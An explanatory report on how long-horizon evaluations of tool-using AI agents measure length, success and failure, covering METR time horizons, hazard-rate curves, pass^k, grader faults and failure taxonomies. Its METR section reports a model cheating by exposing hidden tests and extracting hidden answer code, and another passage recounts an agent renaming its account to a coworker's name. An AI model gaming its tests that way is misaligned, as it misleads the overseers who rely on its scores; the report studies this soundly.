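# Long-horizon tests of tool-using AI agents, and whether the failures they find carry over to real use

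## What is being tested when an agent works over a long horizon?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) that works in a loop. It reads an observation, calls a tool such as a database query or an order form, reads the result and continues until it stops. Long-horizon tests give agents tasks that take dozens to thousands of these steps, in strategy games, simulated businesses, software projects and everyday computer work, and record each step. Researchers use the records to compare models and study how agents fail. Companies that want to give agents real work would also like to use the records to predict how often an agent will fail on the job, but it is much less clear that the tests can support such predictions.

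Two failures are of particular interest. An agent may act on a fact it has not checked, or it may say it will do something later when no person or process is in place to do it. Both are easy to miss if one looks only at how a run ended.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a small firm is running low on printer paper. On Monday, it asks an agent to check the usual supplier's price, reorder the paper, and confirm the following week that the delivery came. The agent has tools to read the firm's records, look up the supplier's price, place orders and set reminders. Its instructions include notes from the previous week that give the price as £18 a box.

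*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how such a loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the paper order follows the same sequence. Software assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call. In the paper order, it first requests a call such as `get_stock("A4 paper")`. The model cannot run the call itself, so the software runs it, gets back "6 boxes", appends the call and the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The model might then request a price query or the order. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, and control returns to the user.

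At each step, the model can use only what is in its prompt and what it learned in training. Every model has a context window, a cap on the amount of text it can process at once, so the prompt cannot grow indefinitely. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. A price that the agent read at step 12 may remain at step 200 only as a line in a summary, perhaps without its date.

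Bolin uses "turn" for the whole exchange from request to final message. In a strategy game, a turn is one round of play and can take many tool calls. A "step" here always means one pass through the loop.

### The software around the model

That surrounding software, usually called the harness, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that the harness, not the model, often limits how long a task an agent can finish. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tested a harness that splits a task into subtasks, gives each one written acceptance criteria and a fresh context, and audits each one. With the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, this harness raised the share of fully completed tasks from 2.8% to 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop-computer tasks, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a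 set of command-line tasks. The designers were measuring their own product, so the exact gains call for some caution.

A harness can also produce failures that look like the model's. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several agents working together. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Because evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a harness and a model working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a failure rate describes the two combined.

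The record of a run is its trajectory. Wang and colleagues write it as an alternating sequence

$$x_0, a_0, o_1, x_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, a_{T-1}, o_T, x_T$$

where each $x$ is the state (the facts about the agent and its environment that bear on the task), each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is the observation that the action returned. The agent chooses its actions from the observations. Whether an action was a good one depends on the state, and much of the state may never have appeared in any observation.

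Developers used to write a separate connection for every data source they wanted a model to use. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard meant to replace these separate connections. AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, describes three participants: the host is the application the user deals with, the server offers the tools and data, and the client is the connector inside the host that connects to one server. In the paper example, the supplier would run a server that advertises `get_price` and `place_order`, and a call would be a short structured message naming the tool and its arguments. MCP is now very widely used, with close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, according to its July release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

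That July version also removed the protocol's own sessions, so each request is now independent. A server that needs to connect one call to the next can give the model an identifier, such as an order number, which the model later passes back as an argument. Long tasks therefore depend slightly more on the agent's context, because the protocol doesn't restore an order number that drops out of it. A test that runs over MCP has the advantage of using the same protocol as commercial systems, but this is little evidence that its tasks resemble real work.

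### Three ways to measure length

"Horizon" means the length of a task. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from how much text a model can process at once and from whether a system keeps information between sessions, both of which people often confuse with it. Even with this definition, researchers measure length in three different units.

The easiest measure of a task's length is the number of steps the agent took, which can be counted from the log. It is a poor measure because a struggling agent takes more steps. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. They also retell a run in which only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a coworker for the location of some code. It renamed its own account to the coworker's name, sent the question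 to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

A task's length is better measured by the fewest steps that can complete it, which *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls the intrinsic horizon. The paper order needs eight tool calls: read the stock level, read the firm's reorder quantity, query the price, check the budget, place the order, read the order back, set a reminder for the delivery date and, when the reminder fires, query the delivery record. If an agent takes fifty steps because it keeps retrying a rejected form, the task is still short and the agent is failing it.

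In tests where agents click through screens, they take many more steps than the tasks need. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) compared 16 computer-use agents with routes people had worked out by hand, and the leading agents' trajectories were 2.7 to 4.3 times longer than necessary. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), three web agents took nearly twice as many steps on tasks they failed as on tasks they completed, mostly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows. Newer agents still take extra steps. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a setup with Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of its tasks but only 56.1% within the number of steps a person needed. The step count also understates how much the agent did, since one of its steps could include up to four actions.

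The fewest-steps measure matters because errors compound. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time and mistakes can't be repaired, an agent completes an eight-step task about 92% of the time and a 200-step task about 13% of the time. This oversimplifies, since real agents sometimes notice and repair mistakes, but it explains why testers want long tasks. The measure also requires knowing the shortest solution, which is feasible for a form-filling job, but probably nobody knows it for a 300-turn strategy game.

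The third unit is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, introduced a measure based on this time. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent can run unattended. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions, often writing in one go a program that a person would build up by trial. The screen-clicking studies found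 that agents took more actions than people, so there is no fixed rate for converting steps into human hours.

Time horizons also vary by type of work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. Since May 2026, METR has also warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set.

The measures also differ in what makes a task long. If length is the fewest steps needed, a thousand separate paper orders make a job of 8,000 steps. METR would count them as one short job done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's view seems more relevant here, because the failures of interest require something late in the task to depend on something early. By that standard, a single paper order is longer than its eight steps and perhaps twenty minutes of a clerk's time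 suggest. It stretches over a week, during which prices and deliveries can change, and none of the three measures accounts for that.

### What the agent does not see

An environment is partially observable when the agent's observations leave out part of the state. People also see only part of the state, but at a screen they notice things they weren't looking for. A clerk who opens a supplier's website to place an order will probably notice a banner about new prices. An agent placing the same order learns the price only if it calls the price tool. Otherwise, its prompt is the same whether the price has held or doubled. Similarly, in CivBench, a test built on the strategy game Civilization VI (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), agents learn only what they query, while a human player takes in the display.

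The contrast has limits, because agents that work from screenshots receive some information without asking for it, though only what the open window shows at that moment. MCP servers can also send notices of changes, but the client has to opt in to each type, and the harness has to pass the notices on to the model.

Suppose the supplier raises the price to £23 on Friday. On Monday the agent reads the stock level, takes £18 from last week's notes and places the order. The price is unchecked state, meaning a fact that an action depends on and that the agent never queried, or has not queried since it could have changed. It would still be unchecked state if the supplier had left it at £18, but the omission would have done no harm.

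The agent then ends with a message saying that the order is placed and that it will confirm delivery next Tuesday. This is a commitment, a concrete future action that the agent says it will take. But a message without a tool call ends the loop, so the agent won't be running on Tuesday. The confirmation will happen only if the agent has already set the reminder, left a record that a later session is sure to read, or got a person to take on the job. If it has done none of these, the commitment is unowned. The same message from a clerk would be fairly reassuring, because the clerk will still be at work on Tuesday and have some memory of having said it.

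### Scores, traces and base rates

A test can score an agent on how its run ended or on the steps it took. An outcome score measures the ending, such as whether the agent passed or won, or how much money it earned. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A trace metric is computed from the steps in the agent's trajectory, regardless of how the run ended.

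An outcome check and a trace metric can disagree completely on the paper order. If the test stops on Monday evening and checks that an order for the right quantity exists, the agent gets full marks despite both failures. A trace metric could catch them by checking whether the agent queried the price before ordering and made a reminder call when it made the promise. But it could also raise a false alarm, for example if a contract fixes the firm's price for the year and the agent reasonably skipped the query.

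Whichever kind of number a test yields, people use it to answer three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a failure can happen, which one well-documented run is enough to show. The second is how often it happens in the test, which takes many runs to estimate and depends on which tasks the designers chose. The third is how often it happens in use. This is the base rate, the frequency of a failure per task, or per opportunity, in a stated population of real uses.

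Failure rates in these tests do not measure how often agents fail in real use, and designers mostly do not intend them to. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two. Anthropic advises that tests of new capabilities should start from a low pass rate. A high failure rate in such a test is partly due to the choice of hard tasks. Some studies leave out successful runs altogether. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that 72% of the failed runs they studied contained evidence against the agent's error before the failure. Because they studied only failed runs, this figure cannot show how often agents fail.

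An agent can fail much more often in a test than in real use even if it behaves the same way in both, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent skips the price check on 30% of orders, whether or not the price has changed. A test designer who wants to study this changes the price before every order, so the agent orders at an outdated price 30% of the time. At a firm whose supplier changes the price before one order in fifty, the agent does so on only 0.6% of orders, a fiftieth of the test rate. At a firm that buys something repriced every morning, the rate would be near 30%.

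The choice of denominator can change the failure rate just as much. An agent can fail to arrange promised follow-up work only when a job leaves something to do later. If one job in ten does, and the agent promises follow-up without arranging it in half of those, the failure rate is 50% per opportunity and 5% per job.

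## How is a run of hundreds of steps turned into a score?

Most tests score a run of several hundred steps by recording only whether it succeeded. Under that rule, much of the difficulty of long tasks comes from the chances of success at each step multiplying together, so the overall chance shrinks as steps are added.

### Multiplying the steps

If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$ and no mistake can be repaired, the chance of completing the task is

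$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. For a 300-step task, an agent needs 99.77% accuracy per step to have an even chance of success, and 99.965% to have a 90% chance. Two models that look equally good on short tasks can therefore score very differently on long ones, and a modest improvement in a model can raise its score a lot.

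Real runs depart from the formula, most obviously because agents repair some of their mistakes. If the 99% agent catches nine of every ten mistakes before they do harm, lasting errors fall to 0.1% of steps, and its success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers read about thirty failed runs by an early GPT-4 and about as many by a later model. They found the later model much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked. Some mistakes can't be repaired, though. An agent can refill a rejected order form, but it can't easily take back an order placed at the wrong price.

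Errors also cluster, since one wrong belief can spoil many later steps. Suppose 100 runs of 100 steps each contain 100 bad steps in total, and a single bad step makes a run fail. If the bad steps fall independently, about 63 runs fail. If they come ten to a run, only ten fail. The error rate per step is 1% in both cases, so nobody can calculate the success rate of whole runs from it without knowing how the errors cluster.

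### Is the failure rate constant?

Steps are awkward to count, so Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time a skilled person needs instead. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $h$ is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the model is right, METR's 50% time horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a two-hour half-life would then succeed 25% of the time on four-hour tasks, 80% of the time on 39-minute tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than two minutes.

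Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

There were already signs that the failure rate is not constant. A constant rate makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported 80% horizons between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, and Ord considered the difference from the predicted third to be within the noise. Human results did not fit a constant rate either. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which at a constant rate would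 leave 6% at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, relied on new fits of METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and $k$ determines whether the failure rate stays constant ($k = 1$), falls as the task goes on ($k < 1$), or rises ($k > 1$). The fitted $k$ was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents do better on very long tasks than his half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. With $k = 0.6$, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has a 99% horizon of only about six seconds. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's curve, and the data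 do not settle which curve is right.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) also casts doubt on the falling failure rate. It points out that a curve drawn through many different tasks mixes how an agent's failure rate changes during a task with how much the tasks differ. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of ten hours, each with a constant failure rate. The agent fails on 28% of all tasks in the first hour, but on only 7% of the remaining tasks in the eleventh, because nearly all of those are the easier kind. The combined curve therefore falls more and more slowly, even though the failure rate never changes within any task.

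Zhao proves that the usual horizon curves cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely anyone measures them. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they share that task's difficulty. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. With a falling rate the matching single task is longer than two hours, and with a rising rate it is shorter. In general,

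$$P(\text{both of two runs succeed at length } t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no model whose 95% interval lay wholly on the falling side. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the intervals from runs in different batches lay wholly on the rising side. In the newer release, the same was true of three of the five models that allowed this comparison, but of none of ten when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks with measured human times. Zhao credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics, and the analysis assumes things that the data cannot confirm, such as that tasks of all lengths have the same spread of difficulty. An apparent rise could also mean that long tasks are harder for agents than one would expect from their human times.

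So the direction of the trend within a task is unknown. Ord's rule is still useful for rough estimates near an agent's 50% point, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how often an agent will fail at a two-minute job, which is the kind of estimate a firm using an agent to order paper would want.

### METR's time horizon

METR's own measure needs no theory of why agents fail. The human times behind it are geometric means of the successful attempts of paid professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, or estimates where reliable timings are missing. METR runs each agent six times on every task, and the curve it fits is logistic in the logarithm of human time:

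$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The 50% horizon is $h$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with task length. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of $h$ when $\beta$ is 1 and less when the curve is flatter. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

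The horizons depend heavily on the times recorded for people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR suspects that its times are too long for an expert, because its contractors start each task without a professional's knowledge of the project. The growth trend is much more robust, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

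The same proportional increase in human time can also add different amounts of difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

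The suite is running short of tasks long enough to measure the most capable agents. If an agent completes nearly everything in the suite, its 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR already called the new suite nearly saturated. In March, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. The warning about values above 16 hours followed in May.

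The score for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026, depends heavily on how runs with cheating are counted. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, and it found more of it than in any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

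METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, and they differ by a factor of at least 24 for the same model on the same runs. Counting cheating as failure gives a fair estimate of how often the model does the task as set, but may understate what it could do without cheating. Counting it as success rewards the model for finding the answer key. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also thinks that how often a model cheats depends partly on the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks.

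On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming harder. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks allow the test to measure longer horizons, but people must judge the open-ended ones, and a horizon that mixes the two will be harder to interpret than one based only on automatic checks.

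### Succeeding every time

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent succeeds half the time on every task, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. The difference matters a lot to somebody deciding whether to use the agent.

The measure that separates them, pass^k, comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test from the company Sierra. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to follow the company's policy and make the right changes in a database. Pass^k is the chance that $k$ separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which rises with $k$ while pass^k falls. If the agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and there are $N$ tasks,

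$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

Testers don't know $p_i$, and raising an observed success rate to the $k$-th power overstates the answer on average. The usual estimate, which Zhao also uses, takes the $c_i$ successes in $n_i$ attempts and counts the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \binom{c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{n_i}{k}$$

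If an agent succeeds in six of ten attempts at a task, pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%, whereas squaring the 60% success rate would give 36%. The formula requires at least $k$ attempts at every task, which takes far more time and compute for a game of several hundred turns than for a five-minute customer query.

The table works out pass^k for three invented agents, all with an average success rate of 60%.

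| How success is spread over the tasks | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 60% of the time | 60% | 36% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 40% of tasks always succeed, 40% succeed half the time, 20% never do | 60% | 50% | 43% | 40% |
| 60% of tasks always succeed, 40% never do | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A firm could work well with the agent in the bottom row by finding out which jobs it can do and giving it only those. Somebody would have to check every job the agent in the top row does.

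Measured agents tend to fall between the extremes. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its pass^8 on tasks of that length is about 33%. If every task had the same 50% chance of success, its pass^8 would be 0.4%. Zhao reports, citing Nguyen and Fithian's paper, that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

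Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, who computed the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. It was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which is based on a single run. A constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

However, pass^k measures only how much an agent's results vary across attempts that start from the same state. If the price of paper never changes in the test, an agent that never checks it will pass eight times out of eight. A real firm's circumstances change from week to week, and a consistent bad habit can go unnoticed until one of those changes causes a failure.

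### Scoring a game before it ends

Repeating a long strategy game eight times per model is usually too expensive, and each game gives only one result, the winner. Some tests get more information from each run by giving partial credit for steps on a hand-made checklist. But if a checklist has eight steps worth one point each, an agent that orders paper without checking the price can still score seven.

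*CivBench* (John Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in the game Civilization V. This report calls it "the Civilization V benchmark" because an unrelated Civilization VI test has the same name. Eight players compete over hundreds of turns and can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. Each turn, the language model receives a written report of the game and sets priorities, and the game's built-in AI moves the units. Because the model doesn't have to ask for the report, the benchmark is poorly suited to finding cases where an agent fails to check the state of the game, but its scoring method would work for other tests.

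The researchers trained statistical models to estimate, from the position at any turn, each player's chance of eventually winning. The inputs were 23 features such as a player's share of technologies, cities and votes. To score a game, they average a player's estimated chances $\hat{p}_{i,s}$ over the turns $s$, giving later turns more weight $w_s$, and divide by the average of the strongest player in that game:

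$$A_i = \frac{\sum_s w_s\,\hat{p}_{i,s}}{\sum_s w_s}, \qquad \text{standing}_i = \frac{A_i}{\max_j A_j}$$

The standings from all games are adjusted for the civilization each player was given, then converted into Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players.

This score depends on the accuracy of the estimated chances of winning. The researchers tested those estimates on games held out from training, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened. Lower is better. Giving all eight players the same chance scores 0.109, predictions based on Civilization's in-game score get 0.088, and the best estimator gets 0.079. The gain is modest because early turns reveal little about who will win, and the errors shrink as games go on. The in-game score did badly whenever somebody won without conquest, so a ready-made points total can be a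 poor measure of progress.

In 146 of 551 games, the player with the best average estimated position did not win, and the researchers adjusted the standings to keep the winner on top. Leaving out this adjustment did not change the top ten places.

In 307 games with seven language models, no setup was reliably better overall than the game's own rule-based AI, whose rating the researchers fixed at 1,500. A dummy player that picked technologies and policies at random got 1,339. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the built-in AI would finish ahead of the dummy in about 72% of pairings. When a weaker model summarised the game report first, Kimi-K2.5's rating rose by 67 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 99. The ratings also depend on who the opponents were. Some ratings settled within 20 to 30 games, while others took 50 to 60. One model's rating started near 1,550 and ended around 1,425.

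Unlike a final result, a curve of winning chances shows when a player's position got worse, but it doesn't show why. If a player leaves a border unguarded and loses a city forty turns later, the curve will probably dip when the city is lost. Metrics computed from the tool calls, like those in CivBench, can record a missed check when it happens.

### When the grader is wrong

All these scores depend on a grader that decides whether a run passed, or at least who won. In most tests the grader is a program that gets less careful testing than the agents do.

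Junjie Chen's *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) traces one fault from the code to the resulting score. The τ-bench grader compares the database as the agent left it with the database as a reference solution would leave it, and checks that the agent's reply contains the required words. The grader resets the database and carries out the reference solution in it, but never restores the agent's version. This does no harm in τ-bench's own software, which records the state the agent left before the reset and doesn't use the database afterward. But Chen's harness scored each run a second time, after the session had ended. By then the database held the result of the reference solution, so the grader compared that result with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

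Chen had 4,320 runs with this fault, from four agents on 30 retail tasks. Fresh runs would have differed, so Chen replayed the recorded tool calls against a clean database. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

The fault also changed which agents looked best. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest under the faulty grading, at 98.0%, but fell to third with about 64% under the corrected grading. Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 97.7% to 73.1% and Qwen3.8-Max from 95.9% to 71.9%, and their corrected scores are too close to name a winner. When nearly every run passes, the differences between agents shrink, and the small gaps that remain are easy to mistake for a ranking.

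The finding is a warning about adapted harnesses, which are common. It doesn't mean that τ-bench's published scores are inflated, and Chen says explicitly that the second reading was the study's own mistake. Chen also cites an audit by Gao and Zhou of 300 completed runs on a successor, τ³-bench, in which the reward conflicted with the recorded actions in 24. METR has also changed or dropped tasks because their scoring had errors or because agents could easily game it. A grader without bugs may still be lenient. In follow-up work, METR found that agents do substantially worse when the assessment covers the work as a whole instead of what an algorithm can check.

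Two simple checks would have caught the fault Chen described: grading a finished run twice to see whether the verdict changes, and confirming that the database still holds what the agent left in it. Chen also tested a fuller set of eight checks by deliberately planting faults in graders. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faults that made a grader behave differently from a sound one. The approach did not work on a second benchmark because Chen could not reconstruct the correct final state outside that benchmark's own software.

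## What kinds of failure do researchers distinguish, and how well do they agree?

A score shows that a run failed, but not what went wrong. To find out, researchers read the trajectories, or have a judge model (a language model that labels or grades another model's work) read them, and sort the failures into types. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues did this for systems in which several agents work together. Their scheme, MAST, has fourteen types in three groups. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that about 42% of the failures came from badly specified tasks and roles, 37% from misunderstandings between agents, and the rest from faulty checking or stopping.

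Three other schemes cover single agents on long tasks. HORIZON classifies failed runs, TRAVERSE classifies individual mistaken steps, and UltraHorizon traces visible errors to two supposed causes. They can therefore describe the same run quite differently.

### Failures as tasks get longer

HORIZON is the benchmark behind *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, for which Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks that agents could already do. For the web and operating-system tasks, for example, they kept only those that GPT-5-mini had completed in a trial run. Extending a task in depth means inserting steps that the agent can't skip. In the paper order, the agent might have to get a manager's approval between checking the budget and placing the order. Extending in breadth means joining separate tasks into one job, such as ordering paper, booking a courier and updating the staff list. The fewest steps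 that complete $k$ joined tasks are

$$H^*_{\text{breadth}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} H^*_i + \varepsilon$$

where $H^*_i$ is the fewest steps for task $i$ and $\varepsilon$ covers the extra work of switching between tasks and checking that one has not disturbed another. Breadth adds length without necessarily making late steps depend on early ones, so it is less useful for studying outdated facts and neglected promises.

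Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both models from 2025, on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot-arm tasks. The agents succeeded in 36.3% of 3,132 runs, and in all four domains they succeeded less often as tasks got longer. In the robot tasks, the GPT-5 agent's success rate dropped from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7% across four increasing task lengths. The failures fall into seven categories.

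| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The environment changes or misbehaves, or the agent misses a change | Someone renames a database's columns, and the agent keeps writing queries with the old names |
| Instruction | The request is unclear, or the agent takes in only part of it | Asked for "churned" users, the agent applies a 30-day rule instead of the company's own definition |
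| False assumption | The agent treats a general belief as a fact about this case | It assumes that every table has a column for the creation date |
| Planning error | Steps are wrong, missing or out of order, or an action doesn't fit the plan | It deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stops applying something it was told or had learned | Told never to touch the payments tables, it later proposes removing an index from them |
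| History error accumulation | An early mistake carries over into later work | An early table includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it |
| Memory limitation | Needed information no longer fits in the agent's context | While scrolling through a list of contributors, it loses the counts it read earlier |

Wang and colleagues think the last three occur mostly in long tasks. Planning errors were the largest category in every domain, from 36.7% of failed operating-system runs to 94.9% of failed robot runs. In the robot tasks, the agent writes its complete plan before the arms move, so it has little opportunity to fail in other ways. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but 2.2% of Claude's, while 32.5% of Claude's were environment failures.

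Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures, including catastrophic forgetting, come to dominate as tasks get longer. But their charts of failure types break failures down by domain and model, not by task length, so they don't show such a change. The claim about forgetting also fits the numbers poorly, since catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together make up about 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. History error accumulation is even rarer, at 0.1% of failed operating-system runs and none in the other domains.

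Some of HORIZON's figures also conflict. The main text puts memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions at 27.5% of all failures, but the appendix gives 20.8% for one model and 6.6% for the other, and no average of the two can be as high as 27.5%. The paper has much better evidence that longer tasks lower success than it has for the causes.

### Labelling each mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at single steps in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They collected 2,518 runs: 1,851 on command-line tasks (which they call "computer use"), 565 on repairing real software, and 102 on analysing biological data. They released the annotations as TRAVERSE.

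A step counts as a mistake if it is a decision that changes something, is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and leads away from every path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. For the software and command-line runs, the data also include labels for every later step.

A judge model then classified each of 6,967 mistakes using a list of 88 types in ten families, which Rahman and colleagues had fixed beforehand. Of the 88 types, 78 occurred. The judge model also marked each mistake as either a root (a new error) or a cascade (a consequence of an earlier one). For example, if an agent orders the wrong paper because it assumed a product code, the assumption is the root. If the agent later tries to confirm delivery of the right paper and the supplier's system rejects the query, the failed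 query is a cascade.

| Family | Share of mistakes | Roots within family | Some of its types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% | rejected command, repeated action, wrong file |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% | unworkable approach, skipped step, ignored constraint |
| Reasoning and inference | 10.8% | 69% | false assumption, misdiagnosed cause, unjustified leap |
| Tool and environment | 6.9% | 75% | missing setup, wrong folder, unchecked state |
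| Metacognition | 4.3% | 19% | failure to adapt, misjudged progress |
| Termination | 2.7% | 62% | premature "done", giving up too early |
| Verification and testing | 2.6% | 43% | inadequate test, ignored failing test |
| Perception | 1.5% | 51% | ignored error message, misread output |
| Memory and context | 1.2% | 74% | forgotten sub-goal, redundant rework |
| Output and formatting | 0.9% | 68% | wrong value, incomplete answer |

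Action mistakes are the most common kind, at 45% of all mistakes, but they make up only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning mistakes together make up 35% of all mistakes but 46% of first mistakes. A single reasoning or planning mistake can lead to a dozen rejected commands, each counted as a separate mistake.

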